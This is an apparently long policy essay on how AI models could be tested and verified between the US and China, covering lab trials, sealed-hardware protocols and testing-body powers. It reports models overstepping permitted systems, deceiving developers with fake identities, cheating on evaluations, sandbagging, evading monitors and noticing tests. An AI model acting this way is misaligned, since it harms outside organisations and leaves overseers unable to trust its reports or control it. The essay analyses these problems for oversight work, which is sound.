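The participants worked on steps that resemble "reverse genetics", or building a virus from its known genetic sequence. For the core steps, they had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assemble two rings of DNA, and then produce particles of a virus commonly used to carry genes into cells. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

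In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fair evidence against a very large benefit to beginners from the models of mid-2025, but it does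 little to show whether there was a modest one.

The trial is even weaker evidence about the worst case. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and set each step as a separate task, so nobody had to complete a whole project. They also tested beginners, and a trained biologist might get much more from the same models. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology says that models are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The trial's cell-growing results suggest the same, but its main result does not.

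A trial like this cannot fit into the 30 days before release that Hassabis and the American government have in mind. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. Before the first session, the researchers had to design the tasks, get ethical approval, and recruit and train the participants. The laboratory work is hard to speed up because cells take time to grow and beginners need time to fail and try again. A trial able to detect a doubling of the odds would have to be bigger or longer than this one. While the trial was running, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Opus 4.1, and the researchers gave both models to the participants.

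Testers could still use long trials indirectly, by completing one on an existing model and then giving that model and each new one the same written questions and a few short laboratory tasks. If a new model did no better than the old one, the old trial would be some guide to its dangers. If it did much better, testers would know only that they could no longer rely on the old trial. They would then have to decide on release without a new trial, or hold the model back for months while they ran one.

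### Scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave

In a cyber test, testers tell the model to attack, whereas in an alignment test they give it an ordinary task and an opportunity to do something forbidden, such as disabling a monitor or accessing systems without permission. They run the scenario many times and read the transcripts, often with the help of another model, to see how often the tested model takes the opportunity. AISI, for instance, has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

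In September 2026 AISI published a test of this kind on GPT-6 Astra. With its cyber classifiers off, the model was supposed to test the security of certain systems inside a simulation. In 29.2% of runs it went outside the permitted systems and completed a supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

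The model's specific actions are more worrying than the percentages. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model occasionally carried out a complete attack.

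This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can behave in this way, but the 29.2% rate doesn't predict how often it would do so for customers, because OpenAI's normal safeguards are meant to block such attacks. The comparison with the older models reflects skill as well as willingness, since an older model that was just as willing but less able to complete a supply-chain attack would have scored lower.

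OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings may well be correct, since a model can be more careful in everyday programming and more reckless in a security exercise. If so, which model ranks as better aligned depends on the tasks the tester chooses.

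Critics suspect that Astra had learned to pass particular tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites results from a "honeypot" test, which gives the model a tempting chance to break the rules. The rate of misbehaviour on this test fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra, but in realistic work settings it fell only by a factor of two or three. The post concludes that OpenAI had trained away specific faults without fixing the underlying problem.

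That may be right, but the post dismisses other explanations too quickly. A model that had really learned to respect limits might also improve most where the limit is most obvious. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended it to explain how the honeypot test relates to the model's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

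Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines alignment tests more than any other kind of test. UK AISI called it the main limitation of its Astra result. In another of the institute's experiments, an AI agent in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. The institute has since built a tool that makes test scenarios look more like real use. But as models get better at noticing small inconsistencies, testers will have to keep making their simulations more convincing.

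A clean result is weaker evidence of safety the more often models recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a model would misbehave badly in real use. If the test exposes nine out of ten such models, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If most of those models recognise the test and behave well, so that it exposes only two in ten, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8%. Running the same scenario 300 times would hardly help, since a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

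Tests can miss rare misbehavior even if the model never detects that it is being tested. A model that misbehaved in one job out of a thousand would get through 300 test runs without a fault about 74% of the time. In a million jobs for customers, it would misbehave about a thousand times.

A failed attempt at a task is better evidence than good behaviour in a test. Testers tell the model to succeed, can give it more time and better tools, and can see in the transcript where it got stuck. They can also train it on similar tasks and try again. These methods don't work for good behaviour, because testers can't push a model into revealing what it would do if it thought nobody was looking.

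Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability either, since it could fail on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to do this and to evade its monitors, the model could remain undetected. But a model without such instructions would need some reason to hide its ability and would have to keep hiding it across many tasks. By contrast, a model can behave well in a test just by doing the job it was given.

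Misbehaviour can also spoil an ability test. In June, the non-profit research group METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

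METR got three very different estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

METR does not consider any of the three a sound measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models. If a treaty required extra precautions for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would need them under two of the counting rules but not the third. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in July.

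METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. Testers cannot determine before release whether a model is hiding faults without deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, though it says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

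### Which tests rivals could agree on

Cyber tests are probably the easiest for two rivals to agree on. Chinese and American testers can check equally well whether a model has recovered a password, and the runs are cheap enough to repeat and fast enough to finish before release. Testers have already used these methods on models from both countries. UK AISI has run its cyber tests on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and has worked with its American counterpart to assess the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

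The two governments may agree on a model's score in a cyber test and still disagree about what to do with it. Both want models that are good at finding flaws, for defence and for espionage, so neither will be eager to set a low limit on that ability. They would also have to replace the tests constantly, as Zero Energy shows, and would have trouble keeping the tasks secret from each other.

Biology comes second because it is easier to agree on in principle than in a particular case. Neither government gains anything if an amateur can make a virus, and both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, so they might accept a stricter limit than they would for hacking. Someone who cares more about a shared purpose than a clear score could therefore put biology first. But written tests, though quick, are a poor guide to what a beginner can do, and a government that wanted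 to release a model could always argue that a high score on one proved nothing. Laboratory trials are a better guide but take months, though the two sides could split the cost of running them on models already on the market.

There is also a case for starting with alignment. Neither government wants an AI agent that attacks systems its operators told it to leave alone. A single clear failure is informative even without agreed thresholds, and testers can show the other side the transcript. But the two governments may define good behaviour differently, since China's existing checks deal largely with political content. Even if they agreed on a definition, they could not put much trust in a pass. American and Chinese testers could still exchange scenarios based on real incidents, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, and treat a failure as grounds for holding a model back, but they should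 not certify a model merely for behaving well.

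## Testing a rival's model while both sides keep their secrets

Even a cyber test that American and Chinese testers both accept would put secrets at risk. The developer wants to protect the model's weights and design, how it was trained and how its safeguards work. The tester wants to protect the questions, because developers could train for them and because some are dangerous or classified, such as one built on a software flaw that only the tester's intelligence service knows about. Governments may also keep the testing procedure secret. The US government's voluntary testing framework might stay private, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

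The test result is the third secret. If Heron, the hypothetical browser-hacking model, succeeds in a test, the transcript contains a working attack. Even if the testers disclosed only a verdict of "too dangerous to release", every intelligence service would learn which model is worth stealing.

Protecting one of these secrets can expose another. Suppose Chinese testers want to try Heron on a browser flaw that nobody has patched. If Heron stays on the company's servers, its weights are safe, but the company can read the question and pass the flaw on to the browser's maker or to the US government. If the company sends the weights to Beijing, the question stays secret, but China has Heron permanently. A sealed machine that prints only "pass" or "fail" could hide both, but the company could not see what Heron had done wrong, and the testers could not tell a real success from a fault in the set-up.

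Limiting what a test reveals limits how much a dishonest tester can smuggle out. A pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 0 to 100 carries fewer than seven. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up eight trillion bits, so nobody could steal it through its scores. Transcripts are riskier because each token can carry about 17 bits if the model has a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens. The 73 million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy could hold about 155 megabytes, more than enough for a company's training code.

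### Five ways of giving access

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Remote queries and visits by testers fit best under oversight, since both depend on what people do and report. A cryptographic proof can be checked mathematically, without relying on those people's word. A neutral facility is infrastructure that both sides have inspected. Protected hardware, meaning chips that hide a program and its data even from the machine's owner, combines proof with infrastructure, because the chip signs a statement of what it ran and that statement is only as reliable as the chip.

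| Method | What the two sides must trust | Cost | Tried on a large model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | That the developer runs the real model, and that testers do not use the answers to train their own | Low | Yes, by friendly testers |
| Testers on the developer's premises | The visitors' discretion and the developer's machines | Vetting and specialist staff | No known case between rivals |
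| Neutral facility | The builders, the guards, the host state and the chips | Probably the highest | No |
| Protected hardware | The chip's maker, and whoever can touch the machine | Roughly 5 to 50 times normal running costs, judging by a small model | Commercial services exist, but the published sealed test used a small model |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the software | Far more computation than protected hardware | No known case for a full frontier test |

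Testers who query a model remotely cannot be sure which model is answering. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing closed models, points out that red-team tests cannot verify that a service is running the expected version of a model. A company worried about Heron's result could secretly substitute a weaker model.

The developer fears distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this in "malicious campaigns", and China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claimed that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Whether or not that is true, many in Washington would see official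 access to an unfiltered Heron as a licence to copy it. Limiting the number of queries would help with short questions but less with cyber ranges, because a single run can produce millions of tokens of expert work for a competitor to imitate.

Testers on the developer's premises could check more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, with the same access as employees while a model is still in training. The analyst Poe Zhao, interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, says Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but the country's rules give outside evaluators no continuing role in a laboratory. Neither government is likely to offer such a role to the other's citizens, because an engineer who spent a month in a rival's laboratory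 would leave knowing some of its methods, whatever contract they had signed.

Testing at a neutral facility would make the visit unnecessary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) considers a data centre that both states have verified and that runs computations without revealing the private data. But the developer would have to send the model's weights there, and after the export-control order that froze Anthropic's models in June, an American company would presumably want a licence first. The technology is also immature. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker (2025) concluded that researchers still had to make significant progress before states could confidently check compliance with rules on large-scale AI.

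Protected hardware can, in principle, keep a model's weights secret from the tester and the test questions secret from the developer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype of such a test and discusses systems from Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia. All four companies are American, so Chinese testers would have to believe that no US agency had obtained a back door. They would be hard to persuade. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to remove Anthropic's models because of flaws that allegedly allow American surveillance.

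The two sides could repeat the test on several makers' chips, and each could believe the signature from the chip it trusted most. But Schnabl and colleagues note that one compromised chip would be enough to leak the weights and the questions. Other researchers want to do without mutually trusted chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes network taps and other controls on the information that enters and leaves a computing cluster, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has the same aim.

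Cryptographic proofs need no trusted chip. In the arrangement Lawfare describes, one party runs agreed code on its private data and proves to the other that the result is correct, without showing the data. Writing from Tsinghua University, Dong (2026) says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already do this without revealing anything about a model's weights. That is true in principle, but Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs for AI models as orders of magnitude slower than protected hardware. The simple version also protects only one side. If the developer runs the code, it can read the questions, so the Chinese testers would still reveal their browser flaw.

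### A sealed test, step by step

Protected hardware therefore comes closest to hiding both the weights and the questions at a bearable cost. Adapted to Heron, the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues would run like this:

1. **Commitment.** The company publishes a fingerprint of Heron's weights, H(W), before it learns anything about the tests. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a file. Anyone with the same file gets the same number, a change to a single weight produces a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches.
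2. **Checking the machine.** Both sides read the software that will run the test. The machine loads it and creates a pair of keys, one public and one that never leaves the machine. The chip signs a statement with the public key and the software's fingerprint, which both sides check.
3. **Loading.** The company encrypts the weights W, and the testers encrypt their tests T, so that only the machine can open them.
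4. **Testing.** The machine confirms that the weights match H(W), runs the tests in an isolated compartment and releases one result, R, which is "pass" or "fail".
5. **Signing.** The chip signs the two fingerprints and the result together, as Sign(H(W), H(T), R), and the machine adds the signed statement to a public log.
6. **Service.** After release, the machines that serve Heron to customers compute the fingerprint of the weights they have loaded. They stop if it differs from H(W). A customer, or a foreign tester posing as one, can ask for signed evidence with each answer.

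Schnabl and colleagues tried their version on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that they had to compress to fit into the sealed machine's memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic replies. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, and was about 100 times slower. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics chip, but their price table lists 100,000 tokens at $5.80 in the sealed machine and $0.12 on the graphics chip, a ratio of about 48. They expect sealed graphics chips to reduce the cost ratio to as little as 5.

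A frontier model's ratios might be quite different, but these give a rough idea of the problem. At 48 times the cost and 100 times the duration, a sealed version of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would cost about $8,000 instead of $168 and last 64 days instead of 15.4 hours, twice as long as the whole American testing period. A government would mind the delay far more than the cost. If both ratios fell to 5, the run would cost $840 and take about three days.

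Compression is a bigger concern for Heron than for a model answering a quiz. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 32-step attack in about 72% of attempts, but at 97% that falls to about 38%. A copy slightly damaged by compression could therefore pass a safety test that the full model would fail. A cyber range is also harder to seal than a list of questions, because the whole simulated network has to go inside with the model.

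Researchers disagree about how soon protected hardware will be able to handle large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* calls it impractical to train or run them entirely inside such hardware, because of memory limits and lost speed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) is more optimistic and cites a commercial Microsoft service that already runs language models this way. Both may be right, since that service may not be able to hold the largest models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that a frontier model runs on many chips at once, so a signed statement from one chip may reveal too little.

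### What can go wrong after a pass

Companies often fine-tune a model, or train it a little further, after its first tests, and H(W) then no longer matches. The fingerprint shows that the weights have changed but not by how much, so a small correction looks the same as training that makes Heron a better hacker. Requiring a new test after every mismatch would lead companies to put off useful repairs, but if testers overlooked small updates, they would have to take the company's word for which ones were small.

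Spot checks could help. The company would commit to a complete record of the further training, and testers would recompute randomly chosen parts of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* adapts this method to large AI models. If the company had falsified 1% of the parts, checking 300 of them would catch it about 95% of the time. A company that needed to falsify only a handful would probably not be caught. Even an honest record only proves that the company followed the agreed procedure, so testers would still have to find out whether the procedure had made Heron more dangerous.

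Heron's safeguards can change while its fingerprint stays the same, because its filters and the instructions it receives before each conversation are separate from its weights. The company could pass the test with strict filters, remove them a week later and still show a matching H(W). The fingerprint could also cover the filters and instructions. Microsoft's service, for instance, approves specific versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions, and publishes which ones. But a company should be able to block a newly discovered jailbreak within hours, without waiting for a foreign tester. Separate fingerprints for weights and safeguards would allow this, because new weights would need a full test and new filters only a quick one.

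The final comparison works only if the machines that serve the model are protected too. Otherwise, a company could test one version of Heron and sell another. Protecting a single test machine is feasible, but a popular model runs in many data centres. A foreign tester would need signed evidence from all of them, or at least from a random sample that the company could not predict.

Whoever houses the machine can attack it. Schnabl and colleagues designed their protocol to withstand physical attacks, but they cite several published methods of breaking protected hardware, some of which extract secrets from the patterns of a machine's activity. An intelligence service with a rival's best model in its own building would have time to look for another method. So the machine should probably be kept where neither government can reach it unobserved, which brings back much of the expense of a neutral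 facility.

Bad tests are also harder to detect when only the verdict is released. METR examined what GPT-5.6 Sol did in its attempts and found that it had cheated, and AISI could disclose the misconfigured router in Zero Energy because it could examine its own set-up. Nobody could do either with a sealed machine that had erased everything except the verdict. A hostile tester could also write a test that every foreign model fails. The two sides could guard against this by running the same sealed tests on an open-weight model whose abilities both already know. If the verdict on that model was clearly wrong, they would know not to trust the tests before anyone used them on Heron.

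Both sides can learn whether such a machine works without risking a secret model. American and Chinese engineers could build one together, load it with an open-weight model and let experts from both countries try to break in. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider verification research well suited to cooperation between rivals.

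### How inspectors check a nuclear warhead

Arms-control engineers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that the object in a container is a real nuclear warhead, but a warhead's radiation can reveal its design. Engineers therefore place an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. A sealed computer takes the measurement, compares it with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and turns on a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. No treaty has yet used one to confirm that an object is a warhead.

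The warhead's owner fears that the box will record secrets, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show green. Engineers can ease both fears by making many identical boxes from simple parts. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle. This check is much harder with AI chips, which have billions of transistors, so neither side could be sure of finding a back door by taking a few apart.

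In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without recording its secrets. Inspectors would beam neutrons through the warhead onto detectors the owner had preloaded so that a genuine warhead would leave an even, blank image. AI testers have no close equivalent, because a model must read the whole question before it can answer.

Models are easier to identify than warheads, but it is harder to decide what to measure. Inspectors need tags and seals to recognise a warhead they measured last year, while a fingerprint identifies a set of weights exactly. The mass of plutonium in a warhead is the same whoever measures it and whichever tools they use, but a model's score depends on its tools and budget. Dong adds that models are opaque and change quickly. He concludes that arms control offers only limited guidance and that AI verification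 has to be continuous rather than a one-off certificate.

### When a test breaks into a real network

A cyber evaluation can cause a real intrusion, whereas a warhead inspection is unlikely to set off the warhead. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during tests involving the evaluation company Irregular. Anthropic's models were looking for flags in a fictional network. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines open to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

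The first of these intrusions was in April. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations that day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, and on 27 July it told Irregular and the three affected organisations, two of which had noticed nothing.

Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. Its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Google disclosed its case in September. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) again attributes the breach to a testing partner's misconfiguration. Irregular considers these breaches, and one at OpenAI, a single issue. It had told all four laboratories in late July, but the cases became public over seven weeks, according to *One vendor, four AI labs,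 one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Government testers have accidents too. Dong cites a UK AISI report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber tests, none of which caused known harm.

All this happened between American companies and a tester they had hired. Suppose instead that Chinese testers had been running Heron when it broke into an American hospital. US investigators would find an intruder under Chinese control, working with its filters off, and three months of silence from Beijing. Espionage would leave much the same evidence. When the evidence fits both explanations, officials tend to fall back on what they already believe, and both governments already fear such attacks. A Chinese ministry that traced an intrusion to American testers would be just as suspicious. Even an honest explanation would not settle the matter, because an intelligence service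 could use a test as cover.

Reporting an intrusion promptly would be better evidence that it was an accident, since a spy has little reason to reveal a break-in the victim has not noticed. In September the United States proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not explain how it would work. Lee and Hedlin object in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in both countries do not provide the information such a channel would need. No federal law specifically requires American companies to report safety incidents to the government. Even a perfect channel would have carried no reports of the intrusions from April to July, because nobody had yet recognised them.

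Testers could prevent many of these accidents by physically disconnecting the test network, which is safer than relying on a software barrier. Pardesi and Dey note that OpenAI's agent reached the internet in July through a previously unknown vulnerability, though nobody had misconfigured anything. Inside a sealed machine with no outside connection, Heron could attack only simulated targets.

But if that machine erased its transcripts to protect the questions, it would also erase the kind of record in which Anthropic found its three incidents. It could instead keep an encrypted copy that can be opened only with a key from each government. Both sides would also record any traffic on the cables leading out of the building. The two governments would have to agree in advance to hand over their keys if those recordings showed an unexplained connection, even though the transcript might reveal the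 testers' browser flaw and Heron's way of exploiting it.

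## What powers a testing body could have

Suppose Heron fails its sealed test. American and Chinese testers agree that it can break into an up-to-date browser, but the company still plans to release it in two weeks. Whether anything stops the release depends on the powers that governments have given the testers. People who want a testing body with "teeth" may have any of six powers in mind:

| Power | What the body could do about Heron | Who would have to grant it |
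|---|---|---|
| Demand access | Make the company submit Heron, without its filters, by a set date | The legislature of the company's home state, or the company itself by contract |
| Publish | Announce that Heron failed, and why | The company, if its contract restricts the testers, and the home state, if the findings are classified |
| Certify | State that Heron meets a standard, or refuse to | Nobody, but the certificate has no force until regulators or buyers insist on it |
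| Delay or bar release | Keep Heron off the market until it passes | The legislature of each state where the company wants to sell |
| Penalise | Fine the company, or expel it from a scheme it needs | A legislature, or the companies that sign up to the scheme |
| Refer | Report the company's home state to other governments, which may impose sanctions | The states that sign the treaty |

A body can have some of these powers without the others. The US testing centre gets its access by contract, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026 that it still had no permanent legal standing. An international body would depend even more on others, because it would have no courts or customs officers. Each state can lend it power only over that state's own companies and market. China could keep Heron out of China, but only the United States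 could stop the company from releasing it at home. If the company released it there, a criminal in a third country could still use it against Chinese browsers.

A power to bar release also needs a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Chinese and Western AI scientists who met in Venice in 2024 proposed that developers demonstrate to their own governments that a model will not cross agreed red lines (their statement appears in full in Gardels, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). For the most capable models, states could also require independent experts to approve the developer's case before release. Anthropic's bill puts the burden on the government, which would have to identify a foreseeable, near-term risk of great harm. The choice matters because tests leave so much uncertain. The Boston laboratory trial, for instance, could not rule out that AI gives beginners modest help. That kind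 of doubt would be enough to block a model under the scientists' rule but not under Anthropic's.

### How other bodies obtain compliance

FINRA, on which Hassabis modelled his plan, gets its power from public law. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only such association. A firm that refuses to hand over its records can lose its membership and therefore its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the commission had a chance to review the decision.

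The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning without government oversight, would resemble FINRA, except that membership would be voluntary. A company it expelled could still sell its models.

Industry funding also raises the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) observes that most of the expertise needed to write AI standards is in a few private organisations. The leading laboratories could use that expertise to write tests that they pass easily and smaller competitors cannot afford, which is roughly what the head of Cohere fears. An independent majority on the board would help, but many of its experts will have worked for a laboratory or will hope to work for one.

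But a testing body that rejected everyone who had worked at an AI company would struggle to find people who could judge the tests. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director of the US centre after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, deals with capture by limiting industry's votes instead. Its environmental, social and economic chambers have equal voting power, so companies cannot win a vote alone.

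An AI testing body could publish its audits and let each state decide how to respond to a bad one, as happens in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. National regulators can act on their own, without an international vote. When the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes but could not add new ones until September 2023. Restrictions on AI models would be harder to enforce, because officials can turn an aircraft away at an airport but have no similar checkpoint for a model that anyone can download.

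The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, puts states with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Foreign banks then treat those states' customers with more suspicion, so a listing costs money even without a treaty or a court. The task force also judges how well a state's laws work in practice, using 11 outcomes. By its own figures, the share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues caution that money laundering is hard to measure, so laws may have improved without reducing crime.

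Lists work less well on powerful states. The task force decides by consensus, and when it suspended Russia's membership in 2023, it did not put Russia on either list, although Ukraine had asked it to list Russia. AI also lacks an equivalent of the banks, which avoid listed countries because their own regulators may punish them for handling dirty money. A company that buys Heron to write software has no such reason to care whether Heron's home state tests models properly.

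The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on how much capital banks should hold, relies on peer pressure. Its standards have no legal force until each member writes them into its own law. Members review one another's rules and publish grades. In 2014 the reviewers found the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU faced no penalty. The AI institutes' network could adopt common test methods this way without waiting for a treaty. But a state that expected to gain from a lax release rule would probably accept the embarrassment of a poor grade.

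The International Atomic Energy Agency's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China, the states whose models matter most, are permanent members of the council and could veto any sanctions against themselves. Permanent members can also protect other states. In 2011 the board referred Syria over a suspected secret reactor, and the council took no action because Russia and China opposed it.

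### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues combine the approaches of aviation, shipping and the FATF in a proposed International AI Organization. It would certify states rather than companies or models, and it would work like this:

1. **Standards.** The organisation agrees minimum rules with national regulators and industry.
2. **National law.** Each state licenses large training projects, the companies that run them and the data centres they use. As an example, the 2023 paper suggests licences for models trained with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
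3. **Certification.** The organisation audits whether a state has adopted the rules and is able to enforce them.
4. **Trade.** Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop exporting AI chips to them.
5. **Lock-in.** A state must write these trade restrictions into its own law to obtain a certificate.

The last step is meant to keep governments from leaving the cost of punishing an offender to others, a common problem with sanctions. A government would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues cite Hoffman and others, who found that treaties backed by trade and finance rules are the most likely to achieve their aims.

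A system that certifies states would also protect many of the secrets that joint testing puts at risk. American testers would examine Heron under American law, and foreign auditors would examine only the American testing system. Small states without expert testers could ask the organisation to monitor their companies. Trager and colleagues point to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example for the organisation's own board, because it reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology.

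But an auditor who never sees Heron has to judge the American testers by their procedures. The auditor could check that they tested Heron, that it failed and that the company then held it back, but would have trouble telling whether an easy test had let a different model through. A trial run on a familiar open-weight model would help here, as it would with sealed tests. Trager and colleagues would also let states run their own checks on foreign regulators, as the American aviation authority does.

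### When a large state refuses

Neither of the leading AI powers would qualify for a certificate now, because neither has binding tests for acute risks. If the other states set up the organisation anyway and the United States refused to change its law, members would have to restrict imports from the world's leading supplier of AI, whose companies also design most of the chips those members need.

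Whether members would obey a ban on AI trade with a state that refuses testing depends on how much each has to lose. Suppose there are ten members, and each does AI trade worth 10 with every other member, or 90 in total. Each could also do trade worth 60 with the state that refuses. A member that ignores the ban loses its certificate, and with it the trade with other members. It would give up 90 to gain 60, so it obeys.

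Suppose one member leaves for some other reason. Each of the remaining nine has trade worth 80 inside the group and could have 70 outside it (60 with the refusing state and 10 with the member that left), so they stay. If a second member leaves, trade is worth 70 inside and 80 outside, and every remaining member would do better to leave too. If trade with the refusing state were worth only 10, five members would have to leave before the rest had a reason to follow.

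Real governments would also weigh the safety benefits of staying against the threat of American retaliation if they did. Trager and colleagues note that the departure of a few key markets could lead others to follow, one after another. Their design is therefore much better at disciplining a small state than a large one. It would still be useful, because it would stop a laboratory from moving to a country with no rules and selling to everyone else from there.

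Members would also struggle to enforce the import ban as written. Customs officers could not tell, for example, whether engineers in a certified country had used Heron to write the software for a car's brakes. A ban on selling the model or access to it would be easier to enforce, but it would put less pressure on the state that refused.

Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow restrictions that protect life or essential security if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. Trager and colleagues think a measure based on an international standard would probably pass. The state that refused could bring a case, but the WTO's appeals body has not had enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so the losing side can stall a ruling by appealing. A large state would be more likely to retaliate with tariffs than to wait for a judgment.

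### Chips and access as inducements

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips, instead of market access, to get states to comply. National regulators would first gain the power to authorise or refuse the release of risky models, and to demand more tests or safeguards. An international agency would then harmonise the national rules and check that states applied them, eventually by inspecting data centres. Under a separate agreement, members would export advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant.

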